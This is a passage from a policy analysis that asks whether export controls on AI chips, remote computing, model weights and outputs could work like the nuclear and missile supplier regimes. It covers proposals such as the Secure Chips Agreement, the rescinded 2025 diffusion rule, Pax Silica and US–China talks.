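Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

The American provider can see the questions, but 5,000 questions from a researcher look much like 5,000 from any other busy customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of outputs to train competing models, and either can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, but it cannot retrieve answers the customer has already saved. A blocked developer can open another account through an intermediary or question a different model, including an open-weight one that it runs itself.

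An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

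The documents show that the practice is widespread, but they do not settle this dispute. The projects they describe mostly trained smaller models for particular tasks, and distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for chips. Events since then will not easily settle the dispute either, because American companies were tightening their protection against distillation at about the same time as the government restricted remote access. If Moonshot's and Z.ai's next models are late, either measure could be responsible.

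### Proposals for an AI supplier regime

Belfield's proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, would build on existing export controls and cover only the most advanced data-centre chips and the equipment for making them. Belfield and colleagues estimate that such chips are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A new International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier training and check whether countries met them. Countries that passed could import as many advanced chips as they liked, while the others could not accumulate large numbers until they complied.

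The agreement needs few founders, because the main producers are in five countries that already cooperate. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China, though China would have a way to regain access if it accepted verification. The proposal has four stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one.
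2. Suppliers document every transfer, and auditors check at random that the chips are where the records say.
3. New chips include security features, which could confirm a chip's location or limit how many chips work together.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries outside the agency.

Belfield calls this agreement a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI, but it is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's full-scope rule of 1992, because the buyer has to accept inspection of its whole frontier programme, not only of the chips it imports. Belfield acknowledges that critics could see the same unfair divide in the agreement as they see in the treaty, and that it would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips.

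*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more drastic measure, a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing. Governments would limit chip production as well as exports, track chips and customers, and require hardware built not to exceed a limit or run without a renewed licence. The regime would be global, so it would restrain developers in the supplier countries too. Participants would gain assurance that nobody else was training a dangerous system, rather than the access to chips that members would get under Belfield's proposal.

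The two proposals would move their thresholds in opposite directions. Belfield expects the threshold for scrutiny to rise over time, so that it continues to affect only the few largest models. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prevent particular capabilities. They would have experts revise the limit, generally downward, as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. They mention 10²⁵ operations, half of what GPT-4 needed, as a possible initial ceiling. The missile regime has not had this difficulty, because a missile that can carry half a tonne 300 kilometres is as dangerous today as it was in 1987.

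Both plans also depend on frontier training continuing to need huge, concentrated stocks of chips. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if developers could train on widely scattered chips, or if algorithms improved enough to make large stocks unnecessary.

The American framework of January 2025 went further than either plan in that it became law. It would have sorted the world's countries into tiers with different access to chips, and required licences for closed weights. The United States had a strong position in the chip market, but it wrote the framework alone, without first securing the cooperation of the states it needed, and partner governments objected to their places in it.

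### A comparison with nuclear and missile goods

| Item | Who supplies it | Can others see a transfer? | Can the supplier reverse it? | How fast could a denied state replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | A small number of exporting states | Yes, and inspectors can visit | Partly, by stopping fuel and parts | Years, usually with another supplier |
| Centrifuge part | Many industrial firms | Often not | No | Months or years, depending on the part |
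| Cryogenic rocket engine | A few space powers | The engine, yes; the know-how, less easily | No | About 20 years in India's case |
| Chip-making equipment | One to three companies at many steps | Yes | Partly, by stopping service and parts | Probably not fully before 2030 |
| Advanced chips | Nvidia and TSMC; Huawei on a small scale | Single shipments often not; large data centres, yes | No, but chips date quickly | In small numbers now; at full scale, probably not this decade |
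| Remote access | Data-centre operators in many countries | The operator sees the use, but perhaps not the real customer | Yes, almost at once | Weeks if another operator will sell; much longer on domestic chips |
| Closed model weights | A handful of developers | Not if someone steals them | No | Months, for a capable rival developer |
| Open model weights | Developers in China, France, the United States and elsewhere | Yes, because publication is public | No | At once, from existing copies |
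| Model outputs | Any company that sells access to a model | The provider sees questions, not their purpose | Only future answers | Days, with another account or model |

Chip-making equipment is the AI input most like the rocket engine. Few companies can make it, buyers cannot hide it, and copying it takes many years even for a government that spends freely. Suppliers also have less room for error with it than with any other input, because a country that gains its own advanced factories no longer needs their chips.

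Chips are as portable as centrifuge parts, and smugglers could move them in much the same way. But a state that cannot buy centrifuges may be able to build them with a small team, whereas no small team can build a competitive AI chip. A bomb programme needs thousands of centrifuges and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips, so in both cases controls can limit the largest projects even if some items get through.

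Remote access gives suppliers more control than they have over any item on the nuclear or missile lists, because a supplier that rents out a chip keeps possession of it. The nearest equivalent is reactor fuel, which the buyer has to keep ordering, but the reactor stays in the buyer's country even if the fuel stops coming.

Weights and outputs are more like the centrifuge designs that Khan took from the Netherlands, but Khan still had to find parts and build a plant, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it the same day on rented chips. A supplier regime could therefore limit which countries train the largest models and how many people those countries can serve, but it could not withhold a model that any developer had already published.

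## Whether AI restraint could do without the consent of constrained states

Chip suppliers already limit who can train the largest AI models without asking the countries concerned. The history of the nuclear and missile regimes suggests that such limits can last. The argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. Supplier regimes lasted for decades without the consent of the states they constrained.
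2. While they lasted, they achieved enough to be worth having.
3. Frontier AI resembles nuclear and missile technology in the ways that mattered.
4. So frontier AI restraint could also last, and achieve enough, without the consent of the states it constrains.

Belfield comes close to this argument in proposing the Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield expects that once the agreement exists, states will want to join to keep their access to advanced chips, whether or not they agreed with it at first. This is Gruber's go-it-alone power applied to AI, and it would produce acquiescence.

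### How well the premises hold

The regimes have lasted without the consent of buyers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is 51 years old and the Missile Technology Control Regime 39, and neither gained the support of the Non-Aligned Movement. But they accommodated states that could sell. France set conditions for joining the London talks, Russia and Ukraine joined the missile regime with their missile industries intact, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China without requiring it to stop selling reactors to Pakistan. The premise that such regimes can last without the consent of constrained states therefore holds for states that can only buy, but mostly not for those that can also supply.

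Whether the regimes achieved "enough" depends on what AI restraint is for. They delayed some programmes, made others more expensive and probably helped a few wavering governments to give up. That was worth a good deal, since most governments would rather live with nine nuclear states than with twenty. An AI regime that aimed to slow a rival could count partial success in the same way. A regime that aimed to stop anyone from building a catastrophically dangerous system could not. Suppose ten developers could build one, and the regime has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, independently of the others. On average it stops nine, which would be an excellent record for a nuclear regime, but the chance that it stops all ten is only

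0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

The claim that AI restraint resembles the supplier regimes is partly right, since it holds better for chips than for published model weights. The resemblance also depends on which states impose the restraints.

### A bloc against China, or a pact with it

An American-led bloc could restrain China, as COCOM restrained the Soviet bloc, or the United States and China could together restrain everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear exports from 1975. People who cite supplier regimes as a precedent often don't make clear which they mean.

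| | Bloc against China | Pact with China |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | COCOM | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| States under constraint | China, and buyers that might pass chips on to it | Every state outside the pact |
| What it needs from China | Failure to catch up, and no crippling retaliation | Limits on its own chip exports and published models |
| What could end it | A Chinese substitute, or the end of the rivalry | A quarrel between the leaders, or a new supplier |

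COCOM lasted more than forty years without Soviet consent, so a bloc can evidently keep denying technology to a great power for a long time. It is much weaker evidence that denial achieves its aim. The Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear warheads, and the missiles to carry them, under the embargo. Its computers fell behind Western ones, but central planning may have contributed as much to that as the embargo did.

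China is also a more important supplier than the Soviet Union was. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that American officials were still trying to restore shipments to "appropriate levels" in September 2026. A bloc can do without China's consent as long as China does not use this leverage fully. It also cannot stop Chinese developers from giving their models to third countries.

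American officials still think denial is working. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China is probably "many years behind" in chips. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own chip industry. If that is the reason, China is accepting worse chips now to depend less on the United States later.

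A pact would require much more from China. Beijing would have to license exports of Huawei's chips, stop its developers from publishing their most capable models, and share information about buyers with Washington. These are a supplier's duties, and China would have to consent to them, because no one could take away its existing technology if it refused.

The two governments have begun to cooperate, but not on anything of this kind. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation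 and competition* (2026). After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

None of these arrangements denies anything to a third country. But Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, twelve years before the London meetings, so such modest arrangements may precede a supplier regime. Rivals can also still agree on weapons. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders reached agreements on nuclear risks at Shenzhen despite their divisions over Ukraine and Iran.

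### What China says it wants

Chinese officials in 2026 called for cooperation on AI risk and for fewer barriers to trade in technology. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later, China's foreign ministry said governments should respond to the technology's development by discussing it more and in depth, and by seeking consensus. In Shenzhen, Xi again asked China and the United States to address AI's security risks together. In December, the ministry repeated its objection to the abuse of export controls, according to 万 and 曹.

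These positions are consistent with a treaty open to everyone, but harder to reconcile with a pact in which China helps the United States ration AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, and a pact would require it to withdraw much of that offer. However, China already criticises export restrictions while belonging to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it evidently tolerates some inconsistency.

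The United States is not ready for a pact either. At the Shenzhen meeting Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier his Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on chips and remote access. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs could test the détente. Pursuing a bloc makes a pact harder to reach. Belfield lists China's objections to the chip controls among the reasons China would probably stay out of an international AI agency, along with general antagonism and Western fears of espionage.

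The controls may instead lead China to negotiate, as American pressure did with Argentina and Brazil. But China, like Russia in 1995, can sell far more from outside a regime than Argentina could.

The precedent therefore supports a pact between the United States and China better than a bloc without China, at least if the regime is meant to outlast changes in great-power relations. But a pact requires the consent of China, the constrained state that matters most, which weakens the argument that AI restraint could do without such consent. At best, the history shows that the United States and China could do without the consent of Indonesia or Brazil, not that the United States could do without China's.

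### The country tiers of 2025

The American AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any earlier measure to a worldwide regime without the consent of the constrained states. The Biden administration issued it on 15 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* explains that, besides its controls on model weights, the rule would have required licences for certain advanced chips worldwide.

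The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Everyone else was in between, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. Each country in this middle tier had a basic allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance until the end of 2027. At about 15,800 units per H100, that is

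790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls, and companies that met American standards could import more.

With the basic allowance of 50,000 chips, a middle-tier country could have trained a model at the frontier of 2025. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have taken about 58 days. But the country would have struggled to keep up as the frontier moved, and its government would have had to explain to voters why Washington trusted it less than its neighbours. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle tier, while Germany was in the top one.

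On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". That explanation is only partly reliable, because the new administration was also keen to discard its predecessor's policies and American companies had lobbied against the rule. Since the tiers never took effect, nobody knows whether middle-tier countries would have resisted, bargained over or tolerated them.

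The episode is more useful as evidence about durability. The United States issued the rule alone and withdrew it 118 days later, after a change of administration. If the Nuclear Suppliers Group had adopted the tiers by consensus, any member could have blocked their repeal. An AI regime made only of American regulations has no such protection, however concentrated the supply of chips.

### India joins Pax Silica

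The Trump administration then courted many of the countries that the rule had offended. In December 2025 the State Department announced Pax Silica, which the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes as an attempt to gather trusted partners to compete with China on AI supply chains. *India Joins Pax Silica*, published by India's World, names ten countries that signed before India. Five of them (Singapore, Israel, Greece, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the rule's middle tier. The others were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain.

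India signed on to Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, as its disputes with Washington over tariffs and energy were easing (Roy 2026, *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*). By late June the group had 24 members. India joined about ten weeks after the launch, whereas it had waited 34 years after its nuclear test for a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Washington had apparently decided that it was better to include a large buyer with its own ambitions from the start.

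India also gave up very little. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology, and they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" for protecting it. The declaration includes no list of controlled goods, no provision for inspections and no promise to refuse a sale that another member has refused. On 15 November 2026 India signed a further declaration with the United States and eight other countries. According to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026), this second declaration neither names China nor gives India automatic access to controlled technology.

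Pax Silica is therefore not yet a supplier regime, and India's signature is weak evidence that it would accept one. India might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. It made much more specific commitments to get its nuclear waiver in 2008 than it did by signing these declarations.

Members of Pax Silica cannot be sure of access either. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the American developer Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that a State Department representative saw no conflict between this restriction and the consortium's purpose. A company in Bangalore that relied on the models might have disagreed, since it would have lost access to them.

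### Limits on the leaders themselves

Nuclear and missile guidelines restrict what members sell but not what they build. AI restraint may have to cover building too, because some of the gravest dangers people attribute to AI would come from the most capable systems, which the leading countries will build first. If developers might lose control of such a system, refusing to sell chips to other countries does not reduce the danger at home.

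Supporters of the analogy can reply that nuclear rivals also limited their own arsenals through separate agreements. The Quincy Institute points out that agreements such as SALT I, the 1972 deal that limited American and Soviet missile launchers, were narrow but had strong verification provisions, and that several were reached at times of intense distrust. Belfield adds that early arms control relied on satellites and other means that each side could use without the other's cooperation. Large AI data centres are also visible from space, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

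This reply shows that rivals can restrain themselves, but each consented to limits in return for limits on the other. It supports the case for a negotiated agreement between the United States and China, not the case for doing without one.

A better reply for a bloc is that denial gives its members time. If China is a year behind, American developers can spend several months testing a model without losing their lead. That would be a serious benefit if they used the time this way, but the administration has given other reasons for wanting a lead. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November Bessent called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A country that thinks its security depends on every month of its lead will not want to give up any of that lead to be more cautious.

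### No promise to enforce

Nuclear suppliers can usually say they are enforcing the buyer's own promise not to build weapons. Such promises also limited the number of states the superpowers had to coerce.

No country has promised to forgo frontier AI, and few seem likely to. In June 2026, 35 countries signed an American-sponsored declaration on AI's opportunities. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". This makes it awkward to ask most of the signatories to accept restrictions.

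The Missile Technology Control Regime is the best evidence that AI restraint could do without consent, since it has survived without an underlying pledge from the states it constrains. AI suppliers may also need to coerce very few states, because hardly any can train a frontier model now.

Both points are sound, but the second relies on most countries being unable to develop frontier AI, which is less stable than a promise not to. If Huawei could export large numbers of advanced chips in 2032, a government that had never renounced frontier AI could buy them without breaking a commitment. It would have no treaty to leave and no inspectors to expel, so other governments would have less warning and a weaker case for punishing it.

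### Months instead of years

The denial of Russian technology probably delayed India's cryogenic engine by about a decade. Moonshot, by contrast, expects the loss of all its overseas computing to add six months or more to each major release. The difference matters because a long delay gives a government time to change its mind. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 5 per cent chance each year of abandoning its programme. Its chance of doing so during the delay is

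over ten years: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

over six months: 1 − 0.95⁰·⁵ ≈ 2.5 per cent

Six months would rarely be long enough for a change of government like Argentina's, and a new government would probably want advanced AI as much as the old one.

In a fast-moving field, though, a month matters more, and defenders can use even a short delay. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the software that banks use. If rivals and criminals get an equally capable model six months later, the banks have six months to repair the flaws. Helberg similarly said that the American government had been cautious over releases because it wanted to keep its partners from being attacked.

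This argument is convincing where defenders know what to fix and can fix it quickly, but less convincing where governments need new institutions. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on full-scope inspections dates from the early 1970s, some thirteen years after the agency's founding. If AI inspections took as long to negotiate and a new generation of models arrived every six months, suppliers would have to delay each of more than twenty generations before the inspectors were ready.

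### What suppliers could offer

The nuclear suppliers could reward compliance by selling a country reactors and fuel while withholding the plants that make bomb material. AI is harder to divide this way, because the same model can help a chemist design a medicine or a poison. A developer can still keep the weights, run the model for customers on its own computers and refuse dangerous requests.

| Offer | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Attraction for the buyer | Main weakness |
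|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips, with inspections | Reactors under safeguards | An AI industry of its own | The supplier cannot take the chips back |
| Rented computing power | Reactor fuel | Quick access without building a data centre | The supplier can cut it off |
| Use of finished models | Medical isotopes | The benefits without the expense of training | Dependence on a foreign company |
| Money for data centres | IAEA technical assistance | Help for countries that could not pay | Small beside the cost of frontier AI |
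| A vote on the rules | Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group | An answer to the complaint about rule-making | Another possible veto |

Belfield would have an international AI agency both share benefits and check compliance. French officials had proposed a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. The fund would be less than 1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Belfield expects frontier training to cost by 2030. It could help a university in Senegal but would hardly compensate India or Brazil for giving up a frontier programme.

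Buyers would also have to trust the offer. The June cut-off, which applied to partners as well as rivals, showed how quickly Washington could withdraw access. The Quincy Institute finds that nuclear inducements are more attractive when several suppliers back them. It also mentions the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve for states whose normal supply fails. Governments could create a similar reserve of computing power, though they would have to keep replacing its chips.

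China is a special case because it can increasingly supply its own chips and has shown little interest in the H200. Offering it slightly better chips would probably not persuade it to restrain its exports or its own developers. It might agree to do so in return for an equal say in the rules and matching limits on American companies, but those are the hardest things for Washington to offer.

### The case for acting without consent

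Refusing to sell a dangerous product does not normally require the buyer's permission. The moral case for refusing without consent is stronger if frontier AI threatens people outside the country that builds it, because a government that allows a reckless training run does not ask its neighbours to consent to the risk. Suppliers who wait for every buyer's agreement would put the wishes of governments that want the technology above the safety of people who might suffer from an accident.

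Waiting for consent could also mean having no restraint at all. The Australia Group began coordinating its controls eight years before the chemical weapons treaty opened for signature. An AI treaty could take at least as long, and the suppliers' advantage in chips may be gone by then. If the suppliers act first, they can still give other states a say in the rules later, as the nuclear and missile regimes did when they admitted Argentina, Brazil and South Africa.

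The burden need not be heavy, either. The controls could cover only the small share of chips that developers need for frontier training. Most hospitals, universities and companies could keep buying what they need. Countries that wanted more could get it by opening their largest data centres to inspection.

### The case against it

A country that cannot buy a reactor can burn coal or build wind turbines. If frontier AI becomes as useful in research, medicine and administration as its developers expect, a country without it may have no good substitute. Even a control on a small share of chips could then decide which economies grow fastest, and the states that lost out would have much better grounds for complaint than India had over a rocket engine.

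The suppliers would also be ruling on cases in which they have a stake. The American government wants to prevent dangerous uses of AI, keep its military advantage and help its companies win customers. Each aim can justify the same refusal, and the buyer cannot tell which one led to it. India had this problem with the cancelled engine contract. Published criteria and an independent appeal would help, but none of the supplier regimes has ever allowed an outsider to appeal.

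Suppliers also have a practical reason to seek consent, because they need help from the governments they constrain. Chips pass through those countries, and developers rent data centres there. Indonesia can object to the nuclear guidelines without weakening them much, since it has few nuclear goods to sell. If it objected to the AI rules, it could decline to investigate who was renting its data centres. The United States could respond by cutting off its chip supply, but that would hurt Indonesian hospitals as well as any shell companies renting there, and might send both to Chinese suppliers.

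The balance between these cases depends on the item. Suppliers have the strongest case for withholding chip-making equipment and very large stocks of advanced chips, if they publish their conditions and restore access to countries that meet them. Their case for restricting finished models is weaker, because the buyer loses more everyday benefits and may be able to download a Chinese alternative. The United States cannot deny access to models that Chinese developers publish, so restraint on those models would have to begin with China's agreement.
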